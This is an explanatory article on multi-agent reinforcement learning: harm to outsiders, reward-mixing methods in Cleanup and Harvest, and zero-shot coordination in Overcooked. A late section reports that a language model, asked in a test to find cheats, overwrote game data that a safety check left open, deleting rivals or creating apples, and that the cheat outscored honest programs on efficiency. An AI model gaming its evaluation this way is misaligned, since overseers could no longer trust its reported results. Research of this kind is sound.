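# Training AI models in shared environments to cooperate without harming others' goals

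## What is being trained, and what counts as harm to someone else's goal

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) covers applications in which agents steer warehouse robots or cars, or trade on an electronic market. In recent work the agents are often language models. Each agent's actions change the environment for the others, so an agent can get better at its own task while making another's harder, either by using up something both need or by being in the way. Teaching agents to work together does not remove the problem, because a group can cooperate very well and still harm someone outside it.

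### One learner, then several

A single learner repeatedly observes its environment and takes an action. After each action, the environment changes and the learner receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The learner's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes, and today this is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

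Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run of the task from beginning to end), usually with later rewards discounted.

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the immediate reward counts. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. This gives the learner a slight reason to reach rewards sooner. Outcomes usually depend partly on chance, so the learner is trained to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over many episodes.

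The usual model for several learners is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits to Shapley (1953) and Littman (1994). It consists of the agents, the possible states of the environment, the actions open to each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a transition rule. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the actions of all the agents.

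Each agent i follows a policy πᵢ, and its expected return Uᵢ(π₁, π₂, …, πₙ) depends on the policies of all n agents. An agent's best policy therefore depends on what the others do, which keeps changing if they are learning too. When the group does badly, it can be hard to tell whose action was to blame, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

The designer also decides how the agents' reward functions relate to each other. An individual reward depends only on how well the agent does at its own goal. A shared reward is a single number that every member of a team receives. Mixed rewards lie in between. For example, an agent might receive its own reward plus some weight w times the sum of everyone else's. This is an individual reward when w = 0 and effectively a shared reward when w = 1, because all the agents then maximize the same total.

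### The smallest social dilemma

Individual rewards can leave every agent worse off than it needed to be. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example, with two players who each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
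| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 1.5 and cooperating earns 1. If the other player defects, defecting earns 0 and cooperating loses 0.5. Defecting earns half a point more in both cases, so two learners that each maximize their own reward can be expected to earn 0 each, although they would earn 1 each if both cooperated. A social dilemma is any situation like this, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do so.

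A shared reward removes the dilemma. The payoffs sum to 2 if both players cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does, so cooperating adds a point to the total whatever the other player chooses. Repeating the game can also help, even with individual rewards. Dafoe and colleagues point to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Against a tit-for-tat player, permanent defection earns 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. Permanent cooperation earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is more than 1.5 whenever γ exceeds one third, so the choice of discount factor determines whether cooperation is worth learning.

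### A shortcut at somebody else's expense

In a prisoner's dilemma, a shared reward resolves the conflict and covers everyone affected, because they are all players. Many groups of agents also affect outsiders. For example, suppose agents A and B share a reward while a third party, C, works nearby on its own task. A and B can reach their goal by a shortcut that ruins C's work or by a longer route that leaves it intact.

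| Route | A and B together | C | Sum over all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Long way | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Training on the shared reward leads A and B to take the shortcut, since it earns them 10 points and the long way earns them 8. This happens because the reward leaves out C's 6 points, not because the learning failed or because A and B aim to harm C. C is an outsider, meaning someone affected by what the learners do but whose interests are not part of their reward. If the designer had rewarded A and B for the total over all three, training would have led to the long way, which totals 14 points to the shortcut's 10.

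This can happen even if C's return counts only in part. If C's return is added to the reward with weight w, the shortcut gives 10 and the long way gives 8 + 6w, so the long way gives the higher reward once w is above one third. That threshold is the pair's gain from the shortcut (2) divided by C's loss (6). The prisoner's dilemma above has the same ratio, since a defector gains half a point and the other player loses one and a half.

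Adding C to the sum does not guarantee C's safety, however, because a large enough gain for some can outweigh any loss to others. If the shortcut earned A and B 20, the total would be 20 with the shortcut and 14 without it, so training on the sum would favor the shortcut despite the harm to C. A designer who finds this unacceptable can limit C's loss instead, which would rule out the shortcut whether it earned A and B 10 or 20.

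### Harm needs a baseline

A baseline makes precise the intuition that the shortcut harms C and the long way does not. Let b be the return C could have expected under some baseline course of events, and let U be the return C can expect given what A and B actually do. The harm to C's goal is b − U, or zero if U is larger. Because both terms are expectations, this measure includes risk. A shortcut with a one-in-ten chance of wiping out C's 6 points does 0.6 points of harm each time, even when nothing breaks.

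Reinforcement learning already has a quantity of roughly this form. Regret, in Murphy's description, is the difference between the expected reward of an agent's policy and that of a reference policy. But regret concerns what the learner itself forgoes, and harm concerns what another party loses. In both cases the answer depends on the reference point, and for harm there are at least three plausible ones:

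- what C would have got had A and B done nothing (inaction)
- what C would have got had the environment stayed as it was at the start (the starting state)
- the most that C could have got, with A and B helping as much as they can (the best reachable)

Suppose C earns 6 if left alone in an unchanging environment and can earn at most 9 in any circumstances. The last three columns below give the harm under each baseline in four situations.

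| Situation | C gets | Inaction | Starting state | Best reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B take the long way | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A and B take the shortcut | 0 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| A flood will cut C's return to 2, and A and B walk past | 2 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| A delivery would raise C's return to 9, and A and B take it for themselves | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The shortcut counts as harm under all three baselines, but their results mostly differ in the other cases. Measured against the best reachable return, even the long way does harm, and A and B can avoid harming C only by dropping their own task and working for C. Measured against the starting state, A and B are responsible for a flood they did not cause, but they do no harm when they take C's delivery, because C ends up no worse off than it began. The inaction baseline fits ordinary judgment best in these four cases. Most people would say that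 taking the delivery harms C, but that walking past the flood does not, though it may be unkind.

Using inaction as the baseline also causes problems, including one that arises only in groups. Suppose A and B both take the shortcut, and either of them alone would have been enough to ruin C's work. If A had done nothing, B would still have ruined it, so A's measured harm is zero. B's is zero for the same reason, even though C has lost 6. The baseline must therefore specify whose inaction it means, and for agents who train as a team the sensible choice is the inaction of the whole team. It must also specify what doing nothing means, which is far from obvious for an agent that is already driving a car.

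The designer also has to find out what C's return is. This is easy in a simulation, where the designer wrote C's reward function, but a human outsider has no written reward function to consult. Dafoe and colleagues note that people may lack adequate access to their own preferences, and that parties with conflicting interests may have reason to misrepresent theirs. For example, C has a reason to report a loss of 60 instead of the true 6 if the higher figure would stop the shortcut.

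### What cooperative AI aims at

Cooperative AI is the research program closest to these questions, and the 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues is its founding statement. The paper led to the creation of a $15 million foundation, according to GovAI's web summary of it, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. The paper defines the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It calls for training environments in which cooperative skills are necessary for success, hard enough to be worth studying, and possible to learn and measure.

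Dafoe and colleagues divide those skills into four groups. Understanding means predicting the consequences of one's actions and what other agents will do. Communication lets agents share information and plans, which is harder when their interests differ and each has reason to mislead the others. Commitment means binding oneself to a course of action so that others can rely on it. Institutions are norms and rules that reward cooperation or enforce it, such as driving on the right, courts and reputation systems.

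Each of these skills can do harm, including the ability to make credible commitments. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, both get 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If one driver credibly commits to going straight, the other's best option is to swerve. This prevents a crash, but it gives the larger payoff to whoever committed first. The ability to make promises believable also makes threats believable.

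The paper also acknowledges that cooperation can harm outsiders. Better cooperation among criminals is bad for their victims, and bidders who cooperate at an auction do so at the seller's expense. The paper nevertheless proposes the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", which holds that large and widespread gains in cooperative skill tend, on balance, to make people better off. The main argument is that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to the excluded is only a second-order effect. The paper also argues that gains in coercive skill largely cancel out when everybody has them, while gains in cooperative skill add up, and that larger cooperative structures seem to have done better historically than small parasitic ones.

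In that last argument, "second-order" describes how an effect comes about, not how large it is. When A and B learn to take the shortcut together, the first-order effect is that they gain 2 points, and the second-order effect is that C loses 6. This would contradict the hypothesis if the hypothesis did not specify that the skills are "widely spread". If C had the same skills and a way to use them, C could offer A and B 3 points to go the long way round. A and B would then end with 11 and C with 3, instead of 10 and nothing, so all three would be better off. Dafoe and colleagues say that the strength of their argument depends on the social context, and they leave it as an open question. In a training environment, the designer controls much of that context, including whether C can speak, bargain or transfer points.

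More recent statements of the aim are broader. The Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course, *What is Cooperative AI?*, describes the aim as improving the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all", which seems to include C. The foundation also published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the field's most complete catalogue of what can go wrong, which sorts failures into three kinds.

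Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same goal to achieve it together. Agents have the same goal only if they succeed or fail together, as teammates do, so two agents who both want a prize that only one can win don't qualify. To show that agents with the same goal can still fail, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, by then an old language model, on driving rules. One learned the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other learned the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The fine-tuned models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without fine-tuning. The experiment is small, and its designers chose conventions that were bound to clash, but it shows that training each agent to follow its own convention correctly can make the pair much worse at coordinating.

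Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome among agents with differing goals that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. This includes social dilemmas, and their example is GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which language models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced at the time kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its own user would not prevent such conflict, because the users' interests may diverge.

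Collusion is unwelcome cooperation, usually secret and at a third party's expense. From 2017, many German filling stations adopted software that adjusts prices automatically. According to a 2020 study by Assad and colleagues, which the report describes, adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across markets with more than one station. Collusion is inferred from the margins alone, though Hammond and colleagues consider the inference strong. Motorists were in C's position because nothing in the software's objective represented their interest in paying less.

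The case of A, B and C fits none of the three categories neatly. A and B coordinate perfectly, so it is not a failure to coordinate. If C cannot compensate them, the shortcut is not a conflict in the report's sense, because the pair would lose 2 points by taking the long way. The case resembles collusion, but it involves no secrecy, and the designer wanted A and B to cooperate as teammates. An environment can therefore pass a test for each of these failures and still produce agents that harm outsiders.

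### What a designer can change

Whoever builds a training environment has three levers: the reward, the partners with whom the agents train, and the rules of the environment.

The most direct way to protect C's goal is to change the reward. The designer can give C's return a weight above one third, cap C's loss, or penalize side effects, meaning changes to the environment that the task did not require.

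Training partners determine what the agents get a chance to learn. The best-known successes of multi-agent learning came in two-player games of pure conflict, such as chess and Go. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, so self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, can work well. Cooperation offers no such guarantee, because many conventions work equally well among agents that share them but fail with everyone else, as the driving experiment showed. Partners also determine whether agents face consequences for harming others. If C is absent from training or is only a passive obstacle, A and B never lose anything by taking the shortcut. If C learns too, and can later withhold help that is worth more than 2 points to the pair after discounting, taking the shortcut leaves them worse off.

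The rules cover what agents can do and observe. A wall across the shortcut would protect C, and so would a toll of more than 2 points. Similar rule changes are possible in real markets. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Cartea and colleagues (2022) in which forcing sellers to set prices in coarser steps obstructed collusion without changing any seller's objective.

The levers differ in their effects after training. Agents that go the long way only to avoid a toll have no reason to do so where there is no toll. Agents whose reward took C into account may carry the habit further, though experiments would have to test whether they extend it to outsiders unlike C. Changing the reward also requires a designer who is willing to do it. Hammond and colleagues warn that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help when self-interested private actors develop the agents independently. If the owner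 of A and B profits from the shortcut, someone with the authority to set rules has to use them to protect C.

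## Cleanup and Harvest: changing the reward so that selfish learners keep a shared resource

Harvest and Cleanup are small computer games in which several agents collect apples from a field that stops producing if nobody takes care of it. Much of the research on changing agents' rewards has used them as test cases. Only the players' returns are at stake, and the designer wrote each player's reward function, so it is clear who has lost what. Learners with individual rewards still fail to protect other agents' goals in these games, even though this clarity should make it easy.

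Both games are sequential social dilemmas, as defined by Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. An agent in such a game walks, turns and picks apples, and whether it has cooperated depends on its policy over hundreds of steps, whereas cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is a single action. To check that a game is a dilemma, researchers mix cooperating and defecting policies in different proportions and compare their average returns. Agents must do better if all cooperate than if all defect, and a cooperator must do better among cooperators than among defectors. Defecting must also earn a higher return than cooperating in some circumstances. If it does so when most others defect, the motive is called "fear", and if it does so when most others cooperate, the motive is called "greed".

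### The rules

The rules below come from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Five agents move around a grid, and each sees only a window of 15 by 15 squares around itself. At every step an agent can move, turn or fire a beam, and each apple it collects earns 1 point. When a beam hits another agent, the agent that fired it loses 1 point and the target is fined 50.

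In Harvest, an apple grows back only if other apples are nearby. The last column below is the average wait for an apple to grow back if the neighboring apples stay where they are.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a spot with three neighbors can produce up to about 50 apples. An agent that picks the last apple in a patch gains 1 point, but the patch then stops producing apples for everyone. If the agent leaves the apple, it gives up that point, and another agent may take the apple a moment later.

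Cleanup puts the apples in an orchard and adds a river some distance away. At each step there is a 50% chance that more waste appears in the river, until waste covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and stop growing when it reaches 40%. Each episode starts with the river at that level, so nobody can earn anything until somebody cleans. Agents have a second beam that removes waste, but using it earns nothing. An agent that cleans spends that time away from the orchard, while others eat the apples that the cleaning made possible.

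Harvest therefore requires agents to hold back, while Cleanup requires them to do unpaid work.

### What agents learn from individual rewards

Selfish learners will harm each other when doing so increases their reward, even if the harm itself is neither rewarded nor penalized. Leibo and colleagues showed this in a simpler game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples that always grow back after a fixed time. An agent can remove the other for a while by hitting it twice with a beam, and hits don't directly change either agent's points. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often if apples were scarce or if removal lasted longer. While one agent was gone, the other could take all the apples.

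Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained twelve agents in a forerunner of Harvest, where each agent could fire a beam that removed its target for 25 steps. An agent training alone learned to harvest sustainably. Twelve agents training together did well at first, when they moved more or less at random. By about episode 900 they had become good at finding apples and began to strip the map of them. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted randomly.

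From about episode 1,500 the total recovered, eventually to slightly above its starting level. The agents had learned to shoot each other rather than to show restraint, and with fewer agents in play at any time, the apples could grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents used the apples much less sustainably.

A designer who watched only the total would have called this a success. Perolat and colleagues therefore measured four things, which later studies have adopted:

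- efficiency, the total reward of all agents per step
- equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality
- sustainability, the average time at which agents collect rewards
- peace, the average number of agents still in play

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside, while the others exhausted most of the remaining map. Inequality rose on maps divided into rooms with a single entrance, where agents could easily exclude others. Selfish learners can preserve a resource by denying it to others, which counts as harm when measured against the inaction baseline.

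### Mixing in the others' rewards

The most direct repair is to make each agent's reward depend partly on what the others earn. One version is reward exchange, in which each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others. Agent i then learns from

Uᵢ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ rⱼ

where r is the reward from the game and the sum covers the other agents. Another agent's point counts w = (1 − s)/(s(n − 1)) times as much as one's own, and this is the same weight w as in the mixed reward described earlier. With seven agents and w = ½, each agent keeps a quarter of its reward and gives an eighth to each of the other six.

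Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, call the largest s that resolves a dilemma its self-interest level. It ranges from 1/n, which amounts to a fully shared reward, to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that defects against a cooperator keeps 1.5s and receives −0.5(1 − s), or 2s − 0.5 in total. Cooperating gives it 1, so defecting no longer gives it more once s falls to ¾. The threshold is the same if the other player defects, and it corresponds to the w = ⅓ calculated earlier.

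Such a calculation is not practical for a grid game. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), Willis and colleagues estimate the self-interest level by training selfish agents and then raising the share of reward they exchange until they switch to collective behavior.

The best recent figures come from *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine games that includes Cleanup and three versions of Harvest. It runs on graphics processors and trains agents at least 50 times faster than the older software. A billion steps of its simplest game take about 3 hours instead of 150 or more, so researchers can now compare many reward settings. The table gives average returns for five weights.

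| Game | Individual (w = 0) | w = ¼ | w = ½ | w = ¾ | Shared (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, two rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coop Mining, valuable ore takes two to four agents to extract. In Gift Refinement, tokens triple in number when one agent gives them to another. A weight of one quarter is enough for Coop Mining but has almost no effect on the open Harvest map, so a designer cannot simply reuse a weight from one game in another.

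In Cleanup, surprisingly, the fully shared reward does much worse than a weight of one half. Results varied a good deal between runs (the standard deviation at one half is 340), but the gap of 810 is still large. Guo and colleagues attribute it to credit assignment. Under a shared reward, an agent that cleans has trouble detecting its own contribution, and an agent that does nothing still benefits from the others' work. Keeping part of the reward individual restores some of the link between what an agent does and what it receives.

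Agents that put too much weight on others' rewards can also waste the resource. Guo and colleagues tested social value orientation, a 2020 method that gives each agent a target for how its reward compares with the others' average.

Uᵢ = rᵢ − k·|θ* − θ|, where θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

The constant k sets the strength of the penalty. A target θ* of 0° means that only the agent's own reward should be large, 45° means equal rewards, and 90° means that only the others' rewards should be large. On the open Harvest map, agents with a target of 90° achieved a return of 255, compared with 420 for agents with a plain shared reward. Guo and colleagues explain that agents with a 90° target may leave apples unpicked so that others can have them. In Cleanup, the return was 51 with a target of 45° and 1,060 with a target of 67.5°.

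### Penalties for being ahead or behind

Hughes and colleagues took a different approach, from behavioral economics. In a well-known model by Fehr and Schmidt (1999), people dislike unequal outcomes, both when they have less than others and when they have more. Hughes and colleagues informally call these two aversions envy and guilt, and turned them into penalties:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

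The first penalty, with weight α, applies when other agents are ahead of agent i, and the second, with weight β, applies when agent i is ahead of them. Agents rarely collect apples at the same moment, so the formula compares running totals e in which older rewards count for less. At each step, an agent's new e is γλ times its previous e, plus its latest reward, where γ is the discount factor and λ is another constant.

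Suppose three agents are playing Cleanup, with γλ = 0.5 to keep the numbers simple. Agent 1 mostly picks apples, agent 2 picks some, and agent 3 has been cleaning. Agent 1 now eats an apple. The weights are α = 5 and β = 0.05, with which Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total before | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Reward this step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
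| Running total after | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Guilt penalty | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Envy penalty | 0 | 5 | 15 |

Agent 1 is ahead of the others by 2 and 4, so its guilt penalty is 0.05/2 × 6 = 0.15, which reduces its reward for eating the apple to 0.85. Had it ignored the apple, its running total would have been 3 and its penalty 0.10. Eating is still better by 0.95 points, so guilt at this weight does not stop an agent from eating. It adds a small penalty that continues while the agent is ahead. Hughes and colleagues point out that the quickest way to reduce this penalty in Cleanup is to clean, because cleaning produces apples for others to eat.

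Envy gives agent 3 a reason to punish agent 1, even though nothing instructs it to. If agent 3 does nothing, its envy penalty is 5/2 × (4 + 2) = 15. If it fines agent 1, agent 1 loses 50 points, which takes its running total to −46, and agent 3's own total drops to −1. Only agent 2 is then ahead of agent 3, by 3 points, so the envy penalty falls to 7.5. Being 45 points ahead of agent 1 adds a guilt penalty of about 1.1. Agent 3 also loses 1 point for firing, so it ends the step at about −9.6 instead of −15.

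The experiments fit this arithmetic. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt penalty reached a high total return, with two of them doing large amounts of cleaning, while the envy penalty did not help. In Harvest, guilt brought a small improvement and envy a much larger one, even when only one agent in five had the envy penalty, because that agent fined the others for overharvesting. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared, which supports their explanation that the penalties give agents an early signal of damage that would otherwise show up much later.

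The envy penalty is a poor way to protect other agents' goals, however. Hughes and colleagues report that agents in Harvest lost huge amounts of their reward to fines. They also built a two-room game in which one agent starts with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent gains nothing by pressing a button that destroys the richer one's remaining apples, but agents with the envy penalty pressed it. A penalty on inequality falls when a richer agent becomes worse off, so it can reward the kind of harm that the designer wants to prevent.

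### Rewarding influence

Each of these methods uses the other agents' rewards, which an agent in the real world usually cannot see. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) proposed a reward that needs only the other agents' actions. Each agent receives the weighted sum αe + βc, where e is its reward from the game and c measures how much it has changed what the others do.

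c = Σ KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

The first term in the brackets gives the probabilities of agent j's possible next actions given the action agent k took. The second gives the average of those probabilities over the actions k might have taken instead. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are, so c is zero if j ignores k. For example, suppose agent j can only go to the orchard or stay at the river. If it goes to the orchard with probability 0.9 after seeing k go there, and with probability 0.5 on average, then c = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

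This reward raised the group's total return in both games, compared with ordinary learners and with learners that could see each other's actions but received no influence reward. In one Cleanup run, the agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple and to stand still otherwise, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples beyond their view. The first version of the method needed access to the other agents' policies during training, but in a later version, each agent learned to predict the others by observing them.

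The influence reward c does not measure anyone's welfare, though. An agent can change what others do by blocking a corridor as well as by signaling where the food is. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be non-cooperative, and that the result may depend on the game and on the balance between α and β. They argue that influence through a separate message channel is safer, because a listener that learns only from its own game reward can ignore messages that do not help it. The learned influence was helpful in these two games, but that result depends on the games as much as on the reward.

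### Adjusting the gradient

A learning algorithm improves a policy by computing a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters alters its loss fastest, and stepping the opposite way. (The loss here is the reward with its sign reversed.) Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, leave the game's rewards alone and change this step. Their method, Altruistic Gradient Adjustment or AgA, replaces the usual gradient with

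ξ̃ = ξc + λ(ξ + Hcᵀξc)

Here ξc is the gradient of the group's loss, and ξ contains the gradients of the agents' individual losses. The matrix Hc holds the second derivatives of the group's loss, which describe how ξc changes with the parameters. The product Hcᵀξc steers training toward or away from points where ξc is zero, depending on the sign of λ. Such a point may be a good solution or an unstable one, so the algorithm uses the local gradients to choose the sign. Li and colleagues prove that, near these points, the right sign moves training toward the stable ones and away from the others.

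In Cleanup, AgA achieved a total return of 105, about 56% above the next best method tested, and in Harvest it led by about 34 points. It also scored slightly higher on equality than training on the group's loss alone (0.959 against 0.948 in Cleanup). These are averages over three runs. AgA's group objective in these games also included a term for equality, so the gradient adjustment may not explain the whole gain. The scores cannot be compared with those from SocialJax, which uses different versions of the games and did not include AgA.

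AgA still requires choosing a weight, λ. Li and colleagues tried 0.1, 1, 100 and 1,000 and found that 100 gave the highest total return. At 1,000, equality in Cleanup fell to 0.905. In a small test game, each AgA training step took 2.7 times as long as a step of ordinary individual learning, although AgA needed far fewer steps. The individual gradients in the formula do not guarantee any agent a minimum return. They affect how training proceeds, but its goal is still a good outcome for the group.

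### Free riders and invisible rewards

In all these experiments, the designer controlled every agent's training. Guo and colleagues also mixed agents trained on a shared reward with agents trained on individual rewards. On the open Harvest map, a single selfish agent severely reduced the others' returns. The cooperators had learned to leave apples so that patches could recover, and the selfish agent took them, including the last ones. When the apples were split between two rooms, only multiple selfish agents did comparable damage, because an agent that had emptied one room had to find its way into the other.

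The problem in Cleanup is greed. Apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate, but once enough do, a free rider earns more than the agents that clean. Hughes and colleagues reported the same weakness, calling their guilt-averse agents "quite exploitable" because cooperation in Cleanup required most of the group to have the penalty. A changed reward restrains only the agents that have it, so tests with unfamiliar agents matter more than a high score among agents that trained together. The Melting Pot suite, from which SocialJax takes most of its games, was designed for such tests.

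Reward mixing, inequity aversion and AgA also require someone to know what each agent earns. Outside a simulation, companies that own different agents may want to keep this information private or, like C in the earlier example, have a reason to misreport it. Researchers have also tried contracts in these games, which let agents pay each other for cleaning or restraint, but somebody still has to verify that the agents did what they were paid for.

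### Letting a language model write the policy

Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, avoided millions of training steps by having language models write policies for Gathering and Cleanup as short Python programs. Ten agents all ran the same program, and the model used the results to revise it, three times in all. In one condition the feedback was only the average reward per agent. In the other it also included measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with a definition of each. The instructions in both conditions were to maximize reward.

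In Cleanup the extra measures helped. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, efficiency was 2.75 instead of 1.79, and equality was 0.54 instead of 0.13. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, efficiency was 1.37 instead of 1.14. In Gathering, efficiency barely differed. Gallego's explanation is that a low reward in Cleanup can mean either too little cleaning or too much, since each use of the cleaning beam in this version subtracts a point. Low sustainability indicates too little cleaning, and low equality indicates that the cleaners are giving up reward for everyone else's benefit. With this information, the model wrote programs that sent more agents to the river as waste built up. Without it, one program allowed only four particular agents to clean.

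The evidence is thin because each condition had only three runs and the ranges overlap. For Gemini in Cleanup, efficiency ranged from 1.44 to 3.49 with the social measures and from 1.16 to 2.57 without them. The results are also weak evidence about selfish agents, because every agent runs the same program and the model maximizes their average reward. The reward is therefore in effect shared, and no free rider can appear. The programs could also read the complete game state, while agents in the original versions saw only their surroundings.

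That access created a security hole. Gallego found no sign that the models cheated in the ordinary runs, but when he asked Claude Opus 4.6 in a separate test to look for ways to cheat, it produced five. A safety check blocked programs from opening files or using the network, but not from overwriting the game's data. One program moved its agent directly onto apples, and another permanently removed all its rivals from play. Others deleted the waste or created apples at every step, and the last combined several of these tricks.

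Removing rivals from play raised the cheating agent's reward from 17 to 103 when the others just walked to the nearest apple. Against agents that also cleaned the river, the cheating agent gained nothing, because it had removed the agents that kept its apples growing. Creating apples raised its reward from 17 to 999 and gave the whole group an efficiency of 5.99, more than twice the 2.75 that Gemini's honest programs averaged with the social measures. Anyone judging the programs by efficiency would therefore have ranked this cheat above the honest programs.

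## Overcooked: learning to work with a partner never met in training

Overcooked is a cooking game in which two players receive one shared reward. Neither player gains by letting the other down, so the game is not a social dilemma. The players can still fail, because there are many equally good ways to divide the work and each may have learned a different one. Researchers use the game to study whether an agent can work with a partner it has never met, a problem they call zero-shot coordination.

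### The kitchen

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) simplified the commercial video game Overcooked for research. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of it. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. Onions and dishes never run out, so only time, space and pots are limited.

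Carroll and colleagues designed five small kitchens:

- Cramped Room, where the cooks easily bump into each other
- Asymmetric Advantages, where a wall separates the cooks, and one is better placed to load pots and the other to deliver soup
- Coordination Ring, a narrow loop around a central counter
- Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make and serve a soup alone
- Counter Circuit, a longer loop where passing onions across the middle is quicker than carrying them around

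### Private conventions

In Coordination Ring, the cooks work well together if both walk clockwise or both walk counterclockwise. If they walk in opposite directions, they collide. An agent training in self-play settles on one direction more or less by chance. It then stops trying the other direction, because it collides with its own copy and earns less reward. This private convention works perfectly with its copy but may fail with any other partner.

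In purely competitive games, by contrast, an opponent's mistakes help the agent. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small decision problems. In the competitive one, the agent expects 3 points but gets 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, it aims for a joint reward of 8, but a mistake by its partner leaves both with 1, the worst possible result.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse agents perform with unfamiliar partners. They trained ten agents separately in each kitchen, then paired each agent with a copy of itself and with the other agents. The last two columns below come from a second experiment, in which training games began from varied situations.

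| Kitchen | Own copy | Another agent | Own copy, varied starts | Another agent, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit layouts, agents lost more than half their score with an unfamiliar partner. Training from varied starting states recovered much of the loss, even though each agent still trained only with its own copy. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures come from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions. A partner with slightly different timing can put an agent in a situation it has never seen, where it may stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion.

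They therefore consider the original game a poor test of coordination. The argument is strong for Forced Coordination, where the gap almost closed, but weaker for the two loops, where gaps of 71 and 44 points remained. The varied starts also came from games between the same agents that later played together in the test, so each agent had indirect experience of its future partners.

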